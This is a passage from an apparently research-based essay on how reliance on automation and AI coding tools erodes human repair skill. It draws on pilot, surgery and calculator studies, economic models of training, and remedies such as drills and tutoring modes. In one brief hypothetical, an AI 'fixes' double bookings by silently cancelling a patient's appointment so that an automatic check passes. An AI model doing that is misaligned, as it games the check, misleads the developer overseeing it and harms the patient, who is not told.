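| Heading indicator was off | 94% | 56% | 38% strayed from their heading |
| All airspeed readings were wrong | 100% | 94% | 94% came close to a stall |

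The pilots almost always remarked that something was odd, but many did not compare the faulty instrument with a working one on the other side of the cockpit. Pilots who diagnosed the problem correctly did not always recover quickly. When the airspeed readings failed, half of the pilots triggered the stall warning at least four times, and one triggered it 13 times.

Mengelkoch and colleagues found the same pattern in a 1971 experiment in which they trained pilots, stopped them flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots' hand-eye skills had held up, but their memory for procedures and similar mental skills had deteriorated considerably. Debugging is almost entirely a mental skill, so the pilots' lasting hand-eye skills probably offer programmers little reassurance.

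Casner and colleagues did not test the pilots before they began using automation, or compare them with similar pilots who did not use it. The evidence that pilots lost skill is fairly strong for radio navigation, because all 16 had trained in it extensively and none had kept practising it. The evidence is weaker for diagnosing faults. Pilots who said they practised dealing with puzzling instruments did no better than the rest, so some may never have been good at it.

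Attention seems to matter too. The researchers asked pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. Pilots whose thoughts strayed more often from the flight made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and triggered more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues suspect that pilots keep their mental skills if they follow along while the computer flies. But easily distracted pilots might do worse during the experiment whether or not they had followed along on past flights.

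### Surgeons who got little practice

Unlike the pilots in Casner's study, who had learned a skill and stopped using it, trainees in robotic surgery often never got the chance to learn. For *Shadow Learning* (2018), Matt Beane spent two years comparing robotic with traditional surgery at five hospitals and interviewed surgeons and trainees at 13 more. In *Medical training in the robotics age leaves tomorrow's surgeons short on skills* (2022), he reports 94 operations and 478 hours of observation.

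A traditional operation usually takes four hands, so the senior surgeon needs the trainee. With a surgical robot, one surgeon can control all four arms from a console. The trainee becomes optional, and letting her operate makes the operation slower and leads to more mistakes. *Learning to Work With Intelligent Machines* (Beane, 2020) describes a typical trainee who would be lucky to operate for more than 15 minutes of a four-hour procedure. In *Shining a Light on Shadow Learning* (UC Santa Barbara, 2020), Beane says that trainees get "ten to twenty times less practice", and that many finish with a licence to use the robot but without crucial skills.

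Only a minority of trainees became competent, mainly by bending the rules. They specialised in robotics early at the expense of general training, spent long hours practising on simulators and watching recordings, or found ways to operate with little supervision.

Beane's study is better evidence about how experts are made than about fragile experts, because the robot does not make decisions as an AI does and the trainees were not producing good work that hid their weakness. A tool can stop juniors from learning even if they never touch it, because it lets a senior person do the work without their help. Yu and Moon's interviews suggest that AI is doing this in software.

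Beane also describes research by Callen Anthony at an investment bank, where junior analysts pulled figures from valuation software and passed them to senior partners to interpret. In one group, juniors ignored this practice and worked through the analysis with the partners. The work was slower and had more mistakes, but the group discovered that different software packages sometimes gave valuations of the same company that differed by billions of dollars. Beane thinks this might never have been discovered if the juniors had only pulled the figures.

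### Calculators and compilers

Some fears about lost skills were exaggerated. When pocket calculators reached schools, many parents and teachers expected children to stop learning arithmetic. In 1986, Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart combined 79 research reports and found that students who used calculators alongside ordinary teaching generally kept their pencil-and-paper skills, and that average students often improved. The exception was fourth grade, at about age nine, when sustained use seemed to hold back basic skills.

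Aimee Ellington reached a similar conclusion in 2003 from 54 studies. Some were withdrawal tests, in which students could use calculators in lessons but not when tested. Even in these studies, calculators had not hindered the development of mathematical skills.

These students were still being taught arithmetic, so the studies do not show that children can skip it. The result for fourth-graders suggests that timing matters, perhaps because many children at that age are still learning the methods a calculator replaces. A novice who has an AI write her first programs is more like a fourth-grader than a teenager who already knows how to multiply.

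The loss of other skills has done little harm. Early programmers wrote instructions in a form close to the computer's own, and some doubted that a compiler could write them as well as they could. Few programmers today could repair a compiler's output by hand. Compilers do make mistakes, and in 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues reported finding more than 325 previously unknown bugs in C compilers. But a programmer who runs into a bug can report it to the specialists who maintain the compiler, and their correction helps everyone who uses it.

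An AI-written booking page has no such specialists. Its double bookings come from a fault in that one program, and improving the AI will not fix the copy the clinic is already using. Someone has to find the fault there, by hand or with another AI. Calculators are different again, because they almost never get a sum wrong. The user can still press the wrong key or choose the wrong sum, but noticing that takes a rough sense of the answer rather than skill at long division.

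### How far the comparison with AI holds

The evidence from pilots probably understates the problem for people who start out with AI. Casner and colleagues warn that their reassuring result about hand-flying assumes that pilots mastered the skill first, and may not hold if training changes. Amy Pritchett, an aerospace engineer, likewise told the Volpe Center, a US transport research centre, that supervising an autopilot is different for people who are used to flying by hand. Many people who build software with AI have never written code without it.

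Pilots also hold licences, train regularly in simulators and have written procedures for many of the failures they are likely to meet. Their autopilot works in much the same way on every flight. A developer using AI may be responsible for a different program each month, each with its own faults, and perhaps no one has ever checked whether he can repair any of them.

In other ways, a programmer's position is easier than a pilot's. A pilot may have seconds to respond and cannot stop the aircraft to think. Bainbridge thought the straightforward answer was to shut the system down wherever that is simple and cheap. A clinic can take its booking page offline for an afternoon and take bookings by phone while the developer restores last week's version or reads the code. Extra time should largely solve the problem that most out-of-the-loop experiments measured, which is not knowing the current state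 of a system. It helps much less if the developer doesn't know what to look for, and most of Sankaranarayanan's free users failed even with half an hour.

AI tools also fail more often than autopilots, and failures can provide practice. Bainbridge noted that operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of experience controlling the plant and thinking about it. That benefit disappears if people hand each failure back to the AI, and it will shrink anyway as the tools improve. *From Here to Autonomy* (Endsley, 2017) describes an "automation conundrum" in which, as a system becomes more reliable, its operators know less about what it is doing and are less likely to take over successfully when they have to. A developer whose AI makes a mistake every day has a reason to keep reading its code. If it makes only one a year, he will probably have stopped reading by the time it happens, and the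 AI may well have already tried and failed to fix the fault.

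## How much does human repair skill matter to a firm, and who pays to keep it?

If AI can repair its own work, a firm has little reason to care whether its staff can. A test without AI would then measure a skill that staff no longer need. Sankaranarayanan's experiment is open to this objection, because a current coding agent would probably find the missing `await` in a minute or two.

AI is now very good at finding small faults. Daxerer, Glock and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?*, planted 610 one-line faults in 144 short Python programs and asked agents built on three current models to name the faulty line. The agents could read the code and a description of what it should do, but could not run the code. They named the right line 98.2% to 99.9% of the time. In case the agents remembered the published originals, the researchers then disguised the programs by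 renaming variables, rearranging loops and adding useless code. The agents still found 96.7% to 99.9% of the faults.

METR reported in November 2026 that public models can complete software tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025. It estimated that this limit doubles about every 3.6 months.

These results leave some room for human repair. METR's figure is the length of task at which a model succeeds only half the time. Daxerer and colleagues' original programs were typically 8 to 19 lines long, and each came with a precise description. The agents knew there was exactly one fault and did not have to fix it. A clinic's booking page is a much larger program, and perhaps nobody has written down what should happen when two people click at the same time.

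### When the AI cannot fix it

Models are less reliable over repeated tries than their single-try scores suggest. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in sets of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but their average chance of getting all four variants right four times each was 86%.

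If errors fell at random, a model that is right 97% of the time would give sixteen right answers in a row only about 61% of the time. The real figure is higher because errors cluster on particular questions. A model that has failed to repair a fault is therefore more likely than usual to fail on it again, which is a problem for anyone who responds by asking again. But the five best models gave at least one right answer in every set, so further tries may help someone who can recognise a right answer. A fragile expert may not know when to stop.

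This is only indirect evidence about software. Nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading images, and none of the tasks involved repairing code. The researchers also chose questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong.

A firm could have a second AI check the first. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, warn that two models with the same design share blind spots, so the checker may approve the errors it should catch. They assume this in their economic model rather than measuring it. A checker from another company would presumably share fewer blind spots.

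Someone also has to be responsible for the result. Suppose an AI stops the double bookings by cancelling the later appointment without telling the patient. An automatic check passes because no slot has two bookings, but the patient still turns up and no doctor is expecting her. The clinic will complain to the developer, who should have judged whether the repair was acceptable. He could take responsibility without understanding the code, much as an insurer does, but then he would pay for failures without preventing them.

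People also seem to do most of the upkeep of AI-written code, or did until recently. In *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?*, Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) followed 508 files that AI agents had added to 100 popular projects before August 2025. Human accounts made 83% of the later changes, though this probably overstates human effort because AI-written changes often appear under a person's account. About 12% of the changes to these files fixed bugs, compared with 17% for similar files written by people. The AI's files may have had fewer bugs, or developers may have avoided changing code they did not understand.

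### Outages and bans

People may also need their own skill when the AI is unavailable. The best-studied case is Italy's ban on ChatGPT, which lasted about a month in spring 2023. In *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) compared Italian users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, with users in other European countries, covering more than 36,000 people in all. Less experienced Italian users briefly produced more and better code after the ban, while experienced users became less productive at routine tasks. The 2024 paper replaced an earlier version, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), which had reported that output fell by about half in the first two business days after the ban.

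If novices depended on the AI, we would expect the ban to hurt them most. Perhaps they had been losing time to ChatGPT's mistakes, which were more common in 2023. ChatGPT was also only four months old, so few people can have lost much skill by using it. Output is also a poor measure of repair. The number of closed issues (bug reports and requests that developers have dealt with) is a better one. *Beyond Code* (2025) describes an analysis of the ban in which that number fell, although overall output did not change significantly.

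The customer-support agents who kept part of their gains during outages mostly dealt with familiar problems, so their results are not a good test of repair either. No study appears to have examined an outage among programmers who use current agents. Researchers could compare how long firms took to fix urgent faults that began during an outage at their AI supplier with how long they took on ordinary days. They could then check whether the difference was larger for developers who had delegated more work to AI. The faults would have to be urgent because developers can leave other faults until the AI comes back.

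*From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) reports one radiotherapy planner's untested fear that if the clinic lost its AI tool for several days, staff would be in trouble before they had relearned how to work without it. For most software firms, outages are a fairly weak reason to keep repair skill, because a second AI supplier probably costs less than training everybody. Faults that no available AI can fix are a better reason.

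### A price for repair skill

The value of repair skill depends on how often such faults occur and how much they cost. For each job, it is roughly:

*f* × (1 − *r*) × (*c*₁ − *c*₀) × *L*

| Symbol | Meaning | Example | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| *f* | Share of jobs that fail | 5% | Invented |
| *r* | Share of failures that the AI fixes | 80% | Invented |
| *c*₁ | Share of the rest that a strong repairer fixes | 62% | Sankaranarayanan's gated group |
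| *c*₀ | Share of the rest that a weak repairer fixes | 23% | Sankaranarayanan's free group |
| *L* | Loss from a failure that nobody repairs | $20,000 | Invented |

Out of 10,000 jobs, 500 fail and the AI fixes 400 of them. Strong repairers fix 62 of the remaining 100, and weak repairers fix 23. The 39 extra repairs save $780,000, or $78 per job. If the AI fixed 98% of failures instead of 80%, only 10 would remain for people to repair, and strong repair skill would be worth $7.80 per job.

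A firm has to compare this gain with the skill's cost. Sankaranarayanan's gated users took about 16 minutes longer to build their applications than free users did. At a hypothetical wage of $60 an hour, the extra time costs $16 per job, which is worth paying to gain $78 but not $7.80. The firm breaks even when the AI fixes about 96% of failures.

Repair skill may still be valuable as AI improves, because people will probably trust AI with larger jobs. A developer who now delegates a booking page may later delegate a payment system. If the AI fixed 98% of failures but the loss from each remaining failure rose to $200,000, repair skill would again be worth $78 per job. Larger jobs may also fail more often.

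The two repair rates are real, but they are the least suitable figures in the example because they come from novices working on one fault, which a current AI could probably fix. The faults an AI leaves behind will be harder. If strong repairers fixed 20% of those and weak repairers 2%, the skill would be worth $36 per job instead of $78. The AI's repair rate may also be lower in practice than in tests, because researchers tell the AI there is a fault, whereas at work someone has to notice it first.

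A firm can also buy repairs from outside. Suppose the AI fixes 98% of failures, and a specialist charges $5,000 to attempt each of the 10 that remain. If the specialist does as well as the gated group, the firm pays $50,000 and gains $78,000. Spending 16 more minutes on each of the 10,000 jobs would cost $160,000. But the specialist might do worse, because he would be working in code he had never seen.

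UQ Business School's *What happens when we outsource boring but important work to AI?* (2024) describes accountants who had relied for years on software that tracked the value of a company's equipment and buildings. The software followed fixed rules and did not use AI. The accountants' firm realised that they had lost the skill only when a client found errors in reports they had prepared by hand. The firm had to pay the software's supplier to correct the errors, and the accountants eventually relearned the work.

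Buying repairs from specialists makes sense for a single firm, but if every firm plans to do this and none trains specialists, there will be too few of them.

### Why firms may pay too little

Employers can see finished work much more easily than understanding. Based on the building times in Sankaranarayanan's experiment, a junior who used AI freely could finish four applications in the time it took one who had to explain the code to finish three. Unless something broke, the first would look like the better worker. *The AI Expertise Paradox*, in Issues in Science and Technology, makes a similar argument about professions that promote people for early output, such as academic papers or patients treated. Juniors who spend time mastering the material risk falling behind those who use AI to produce more, so even able people may have good reason to skip the learning.

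Trained workers can also leave. The economist Gary Becker argued that firms will not pay for skills that workers can use elsewhere, because a rival that spent nothing on training can afford to pay them more. Luis Garicano's *The AI Becker problem*, published in Silicon Continent, applies this argument to AI. General debugging is a skill that workers can use elsewhere. Knowledge of one firm's payment system is less useful to a rival, so that firm has a better reason to pay for it.

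These two explanations partly conflict. If a rival firm cannot see who is good at repair, it does not know whom to poach, and the firm that trained the workers can keep the benefit. But a worker whose skill nobody can see will not get a raise for it, and so has less reason to learn it.

Workers may also stop checking because they do not bear the full consequences of a mistake. In the Tuck School of Business podcast *When AI Leads to Skill Decay*, Rob Shumsky and Alva Taylor describe a model they built with James Siderius in which this problem is worst when AI is good but not perfect. People check an AI that is often wrong and don't need to check one that never is. When the AI is usually right but still makes mistakes, they are tempted to pass its work along, and firms have to pay more to keep them attentive.

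A simplified example shows how a better AI can then cost a firm money. Suppose checking catches every error but takes effort that a worker values at $10, and each missed error costs the firm $2,000. The firm pays a bonus for correct work and cannot cut basic pay to offset it. If the AI is right 80% of the time, a worker who does not check still gets the bonus 80% of the time. Checking raises that chance to 100%, a gain of only 20 percentage points, so the bonus must be at least $50 to make checking worth the worker's effort.

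| AI is right | Bonus needed for checking | Expected loss without checking | Firm's cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $20 | $1,000 | Pay the $20 bonus |
| 80% | $50 | $400 | Pay the $50 bonus |
| 95% | $200 | $100 | Accept the $100 loss |
| 99% | $1,000 | $20 | Accept the $20 loss |

When the AI improves from 80% to 95%, the firm's cost doubles from $50 to $100 and its workers stop checking. In Shumsky and Taylor's model, people who stop paying attention also lose skill, and they lose it faster on complex tasks than on simple ones. Making it easier to relearn a skill does not always help, because people may stop checking if they think they can catch up later.

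### Amazon's disputed outages

Amazon's recent outages show how hard it is to tell from outside whether a firm has spent too little on maintaining human understanding. Ginac gives the following history. In 2024, Amazon reported that an AI agent had upgraded tens of thousands of applications, saving an estimated 4,500 years of developers' work, and that developers had shipped 79% of its automatically generated code reviews without further changes. In November 2025, an internal memo recommended another AI tool, Kiro, and ruled out support for other firms' alternatives. One of Amazon's cloud services was interrupted in December. On 5 March 2026, Amazon's shopping site and app were down for roughly six hours, which the company attributed to a software deployment.

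Amazon disputed press reports that blamed AI. It said the December interruption was caused by an employee's mistake with access controls, which could have happened with any developer tool. It also said that only one of the March incidents involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. In that one incident, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon updated the wiki, and after the December interruption it began requiring a colleague's review before anyone could access live systems.

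Ginac sees the sequence as a case in which a firm's usual measures gave no warning that people might not understand its systems. He argues that both remedies limit the damage from mistakes, but that neither builds understanding or tests for it. He calls this an interpretation and concedes that time pressure, misplaced trust or a weak process would fit the facts equally well. The public record doesn't show what the engineer knew.

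By Amazon's account, the case looks more like misplaced trust than weak repair ability, and correcting the wiki was a sensible response. Amazon's remedies lower the share of jobs that fail (*f* in the formula) rather than raise the share of failures that people can repair, which may well be better value. To judge the engineers' repair ability, one would need to know how much of the six hours they spent finding the cause, and how long similar outages lasted before engineers used AI.

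### A manager's gain and a worker's loss

Economists have modelled how firms use and lose skill in general. None of these models uses data on repair, so they show what would follow from their assumptions, not how large the problem is.

Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, model a manager who chooses how much of a worker's job to do with AI. The worker's output is:

(1 − *u*)*S* + (*α* + *βS* − *γu*)*u*

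Here *u* is the share of work done with AI and *S* is the worker's skill, measured by what they produce alone. The AI adds *α* for every user, and *βS* depends on the user's skill. *γu* reflects diminishing returns, because people delegate the easiest tasks first. Skill grows with practice and fades with AI use, so a worker who uses AI for half the job ends up with half their potential skill.

The table gives an example calculated from these equations. The worker starts with full skill and produces 1 without AI. *α*, *β* and *γ* are all 1, and skill adjusts at a rate of 0.3. The two managers differ only in how heavily they discount the future.

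| | Patient manager (10% discount rate) | Impatient manager (50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of work done with AI | 12.5% | 31% |
| Output at first | 1.11 | 1.21 |
| Output in the long run | 0.98 | 0.90 |

The patient manager knows that skill will fade and adopts AI anyway, because the early gains outweigh a small, permanent loss. The impatient manager uses more AI and does more damage. A worker who discounts the future at 10% would be better off if this manager had never adopted AI. Caosun and Aral call this the augmentation trap. The trap is more likely when a worker's skill has value that the manager ignores, such as better prospects at another firm. In another version of the model, where the AI depends less on its user's skill, experienced workers reach their full potential while less experienced ones lose all their skill.

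The trap depends on how much the AI can do alone. In the patient manager's case, long-run output would exceed 1 if *α* rose above 1.25. Caosun and Aral also assume that all AI use displaces practice, which does not hold for the people who wrote better cover letters after practising with AI. *Cognitive Debt* (2026), another formal model, avoids this assumption. It counts AI use as outsourcing only if the AI does the reasoning, so using it purely as a tutor or checker counts as zero.

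In some models, firms have a reason to pay for skill. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) models a firm where workers solve routine problems and pass harder ones to experts. The AI makes convincing mistakes, which workers can catch only in areas they understand. If the AI takes over the workers' tasks, the firm hires fewer but more knowledgeable workers, because passing problems to experts is expensive. If the AI instead extends what workers can do, or helps the experts, the firm can hire people who know less.

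This is encouraging, but the firm in the model can choose how much its workers know. A real employer who judges applicants by AI-assisted work may hire fragile experts by mistake. Xu and colleagues also find that demand for experts can hold steady or rise while AI is still improving, so a firm that cuts senior staff early may run short of people to handle exceptions.

Hasan, Oettl and Samila (2025) argue in *From Model Design to Organizational Design* that a simple chat window moves complexity to engineers and compliance staff rather than removing it. These specialists remain necessary because when the underlying system fails, only people who understand it can find out why. The firm may therefore spend less on the person using the chat window and more on the specialists.

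### Who trains the next expert?

Juniors have traditionally done dull work in exchange for their training. According to Silicon Continent, a law firm can bill a first-year lawyer's contract reviews at $400 to $600 an hour, which helps the firm recover some of the cost of training before the lawyer can leave. If AI reviews the contracts, the junior has less to offer in return for training.

Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, model this exchange. AI reduces the value of a beginner's work, but it can also make a fully trained person more productive. In their model, training is at least as profitable as it was before AI if a fully trained person produces more than *e* (about 2.72) times as much as a novice who knows just enough to outperform the AI. Suppose the expert produces $600 of work an hour and the novice $150. The ratio is 4, so training still pays. If better AI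 raised the novice's output to $300 an hour without helping the expert, the ratio would be 2 and training might no longer pay.

The result assumes that juniors cannot pay up front or make a binding promise to pay later. Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) describes ways round this. Juniors could agree to work for lower pay for a long period after training, or governments could offer grants and loans. Rayo would prefer that universities teach general principles, so that graduates start out more useful than the AI alone. Each option shifts the cost to the junior, taxpayers or whoever pays for university.

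Training can also get worse without any loss of junior jobs. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models an economy in which each novice works for one expert and acquires exactly that expert's skill. For example, if there are 12 novices and each expert needs four, the best three experts train everybody. If AI then takes over a quarter of the novices' tasks, each expert needs only three novices, and the other three go to the fourth-best expert. All 12 still have jobs, and output rises because a fourth expert is now producing. But three novices learn from someone less skilled and will later pass on less.

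In Ide's model, the novices would pay to stay with the best experts if they could, but they have no savings, cannot borrow against future earnings and cannot accept a wage below zero. The result reverses if AI saves the best experts so much time that they take on more projects and train more novices in total. It would therefore be useful to track how many juniors have jobs and whom they learn from.

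Catalini and colleagues concentrate on lost practice. In their model, people gain skill at a rate that depends on education multiplied by practice, each raised to a power. If the two matter equally, cutting practice by three-quarters halves how fast people learn, and eliminating it stops learning altogether, however much they study. Simulated practice can replace real work if it is realistic enough. But unlike real work, it earns no money while people learn, so someone has to pay for it.

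Firms seem to be hiring fewer juniors. Xu and colleagues cite research finding that early-career employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 13% after 2022, while senior employment held steady or grew. Another study they cite found that firms adopting AI had 9% to 10% fewer junior staff within six quarters, mainly because they hired less. These findings fit the concern about training based on the models, but they do not show that the juniors who still get jobs learn less than their predecessors did.

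### Costs outside the firm

A firm's own loss from a failure may be much smaller than the total loss. If double bookings waste an afternoon for each of 100 patients but the developer only has to pay a refund, the developer will count only the refund. Catalini and colleagues argue that firms will therefore release AI work that nobody has properly checked, keeping the gains while others carry much of the risk. They propose liability rules that would make firms pay for the damage, which would raise *L* in the formula and give firms more reason to keep repair skill.

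Repair also produces knowledge that other people can use. A developer who traces an odd fault learns about her own system and may also discover a quirk in a widely used framework. If she posts it on Stack Overflow, hundreds of strangers may save an hour each, but her employer earns nothing from that.

In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) model how one person's effort adds to the general knowledge that everyone shares. People need both general knowledge and knowledge of their own situation, and the same effort produces some of each. AI agents give good advice about a person's situation, so people make less effort. Their decisions improve at first, but they add less to general knowledge. If effort falls sharply enough and the AI is accurate enough, general knowledge eventually disappears. Making AI more accurate can therefore leave people worse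 off in the long run.

According to a summary from the MIT Stone Center, one drastic policy drawn from the model is for governments to temporarily halt the use of AI agents until shared knowledge recovers, and then permanently cap the agents' accuracy. A milder remedy that also works in the model is to get better at collecting and sharing what people learn.

*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) objects that the collapse depends on how strongly people's effort responds to AI, which nobody has measured, and that a cap on accuracy is politically infeasible. It also challenges the assumption that AI cannot produce general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues do consider a version in which AI adds some knowledge of its own, and in that version general knowledge shrinks but does not vanish.

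The objection about AI's own discoveries has become stronger. Kelly and colleagues mention AI-assisted progress, formally verified by computer, on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics. But a computer can check a proof without information about the outside world. Much of what developers learn from failures is how particular systems behave in use, and an AI can learn that only if someone gives it access to those systems or writes down what went wrong.

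## What helps people keep the ability to repair?

A firm worried about failures it cannot repair can either help its staff understand the work or limit the damage when they don't. Ginac sorts remedies for software teams into these two kinds and warns that firms easily confuse them. For example, a second reviewer may stop a fault from reaching customers without anyone understanding the system better. Ginac has not tested any of the remedies he proposes.

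### Limiting the damage

Staged releases and rollbacks are useful to a firm with fragile experts because neither requires the developers to know why a program failed. In a staged release, the firm gives a new version to a few customers before the rest. In a rollback, it restores the previous version.

Staged releases, in which a few users try a new version first, work best against common, obvious faults. Suppose a developer supplies a booking page to 20 clinics that each take 200 bookings a week, and a new version double-books one appointment in 2,000. If all the clinics use it, about two double bookings will happen each week. If one clinic tries it alone for a week, the chance of a double booking in that week is only about one in ten, so the fault will probably go unnoticed and reach all 20.

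A rollback stops new double bookings, but the old ones stay in the database. Someone has to find those patients and phone them. If the clinics need the new version, someone still has to fix it.

Ginac also recommends automatic tests of rules that must always hold, such as "no appointment has two patients". A program tries thousands of random bookings and reports any that break the rule, which can expose cases the developer never thought of. But the program will find this fault only if it makes two bookings at the same moment, and the developer has to know enough to ask for that.

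### Why a senior reviewer may miss the fault

Many firms rely on review by a colleague. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), Amazon's 90-day "code safety reset" required two-person review and formal approval for changes to around 335 critical systems.

Such a review depends on the reviewer knowing how the system works now. Ginac's veteran engineer approved every AI-written change to her payment service, including the one that gave each retry a new key. She presumably judged it against the system she had built, in which the key stayed the same across retries. A second reviewer who had learned the system from her would probably miss the fault too. Two reviewers who each catch half of all faults will together catch 75% if their misses are unrelated, but only 50% if they miss the same faults. Ginac adds that more reviewing makes lapses of attention more likely.

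He proposes that the maintainer work out important changes herself instead of only reading them. The firm would decide in advance which changes count as important, such as those that touch customers' data. He concedes that this would slow delivery.

Ginac's scenario review probably takes less effort. Before a release, the person responsible explains what the change would do in a particular failure. If someone had asked the engineer what would happen when a payment confirmation got lost, she would have had to trace the retry, and would probably have seen that the new key let the customer pay twice. That would have prevented the fault and updated her understanding of the system. However, someone has to think of the right failure to ask about.

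### A chatbot and a guided tutor

The best-known trial of a tool designed to protect learning took place in a Turkish high school. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) compared three ways of practising mathematics among nearly 1,000 pupils. The trial ran in autumn 2023, with four 90-minute sessions in about fifty classrooms, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. One group used a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT, another used a tutor that included input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers, and a third had only textbooks and notes. Both AI tools used GPT-4, a model from early 2023.

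Tsipursky (2026) summarises the results in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*. During practice, pupils with the chatbot scored 48% higher than pupils without AI, and pupils with the tutor scored 127% higher. In a later exam without AI, the chatbot group scored 17% lower than the pupils who had never had AI, or about 50 marks if those pupils had averaged 60. The tutor group did about as well as the pupils who had never had AI.

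The tutor therefore prevented the harm, but the large advantage its users had in practice did not carry over to the exam. The trial does not show why the tutor was safer than the chatbot, because they differed in both the hints and the teachers' input. The exam tested whether pupils could solve problems, not whether they could find mistakes in a solution.

Unrestricted AI can improve learning. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), undergraduates learned about an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay, with or without ordinary AI tools. Those with AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on tests taken without it, and the gain was still there a week later. Their essays were hardly any better. Perhaps the result differs from the Turkish one because people can learn facts from an AI's answer more easily than a method.

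### Learning modes and feedback

AI companies now offer modes that guide users instead of just giving them answers. OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) reports early results from a randomised study of ChatGPT's study mode with over 300 college students. Students with study mode scored roughly 15% higher on a microeconomics exam than those who used Google and YouTube without AI summaries. In neuroscience, there was no clear difference, and technical problems had cut into some students' study time. OpenAI did not compare study mode with ordinary ChatGPT, so the study does not show that the guidance caused the higher scores.

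The coding tool Claude Code has a learning mode that leaves small but important pieces of a program for the developer to write. This could help if the developer has to write the code that reserves an appointment, but would hardly help if they only have to set the colour of a button. According to *Vibe Coding*, nobody has evaluated whether this mode or ChatGPT's learning mode closes the gap in understanding.

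An alternative is to leave the AI unrestricted and show people how they are using it. *Designing Against Deskilling* reports an August 2026 experiment in which 704 people practised fractions and then took a test without AI. The assistant gave guidance by default and a full answer only on request. After each problem, some people read a short note about how they had used the assistant and what that meant for their practice. Others earned 10 points for a correct answer if they had asked for no more than guidance, but only 1 if they had asked for the full answer. Another group received both.

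| Practice | Problems on which people asked for the full answer | Later score without AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Not applicable | 65% |
| AI only | 18% | 62% |
| AI with feedback | 13% | 67% |
| AI with points | 15% | 58% |
| AI with both | 10% | 64% |

The two groups with feedback averaged about 66% on the test, and the two AI groups without it averaged 60%. The researchers had predicted an improvement and tested only for that, which made statistical significance easier to reach. The ordinary 95% interval just includes no effect, so the result is promising but needs repeating. Feedback brought people up to about the level of those who had practised without AI, but not above it. The points made people use the assistant less, but had no clear effect on requests for full answers or on test scores.

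AI alone did no clear harm here, perhaps because people had to ask for a full answer. Fewer than 40% of the AI-only group ever did. So a small obstacle to getting full answers may be worth having. In the logic-puzzle experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, people also used AI more when asking for help cost them less.

### Explaining, or answering first

There is good evidence from outside programming that people learn by explaining. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* cites a meta-analysis of 64 studies in which prompting people to explain their own reasoning moderately improved their learning. This makes the Explanation Gate's benefit more believable, although answering its questions may have been practice for the repair test.

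Another approach is to make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a review of this research, concludes that doing this, or withholding information, reduces automation bias more reliably than having the AI explain itself, at least in one-off decisions. But three such measures failed in an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk of violence in psychiatric cases. They failed particularly among people who least enjoy effortful thinking, who may need the most help.

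In the clinical trial *From Tool to Teammate*, clinicians who answered before seeing the AI's opinion did no better than those who saw it first. Clinicians scored 75% without AI, 85% when they saw its opinion first and 82% when they answered first. The difference between 85% and 82% could easily be chance, but clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first did better on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI alone averaged 87%, so clinicians who kept their own first answer presumably often rejected a better one.

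These experiments measured decisions made with AI, not what people could do later without it. Answering first might preserve a skill by giving people practice, even if it doesn't improve the decision at hand. Some employers are relying on this practice. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) reports that Shell requires early-career staff to frame a problem before they use AI.

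### Practising for rare failures

Real failures give people practice at repair, but these failures become rarer as tools improve. If six engineers share three serious failures a year, each of them leads a repair about once every two years. A monthly drill would also let each engineer lead two practice repairs a year.

In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often in suitable conditions, because it was concerned that constant use of the autopilot could weaken their skills. But flying by hand does not necessarily give pilots practice at navigating or finding the cause of instrument faults, the weaker skills among the pilots Casner and colleagues tested.

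Simulators let pilots practise emergencies, but the usual sessions may teach them to respond to a problem better than to diagnose it, because a pilot who knows that the session includes a stall does not have to recognise one. In another simulator study, also from 2013, Casner and two colleagues gave 18 airline pilots three problems that pilots had to practise regularly, such as a stall. The pilots responded well when the problems came up as they did in training, but their responses were worse and varied widely when the problems came as a surprise.

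More varied training may help. Annemarie Landman and colleagues found in 2018 that pilots who had trained with unpredictable, varied scenarios handled a new surprise better than pilots whose training had been predictable. The study was small, and it tested pilots soon after training, so it does not show how long the benefit lasts.

Software firms also stage failures. Netflix built a program called Chaos Monkey that shuts down servers at random during working hours, when engineers are available to respond. This mainly tests the system, because a well-designed service keeps running and engineers have nothing to diagnose. Google's "Wheel of Misfortune" is closer to repair practice. One engineer works through a past or imagined outage while a colleague describes what each check would show. No controlled study appears to have tested whether either exercise preserves engineers' ability to diagnose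 new faults.

A drill for fragile experts would have to include the steps that AI normally handles. A colleague could plant a fault in a copy of the booking system and tell the developer only what a patient complained about. The developer would then have half an hour to find the cause without AI. A firm could test whether such drills work by randomly assigning half its developers to them and, six months later, testing everyone on an unfamiliar kind of fault.

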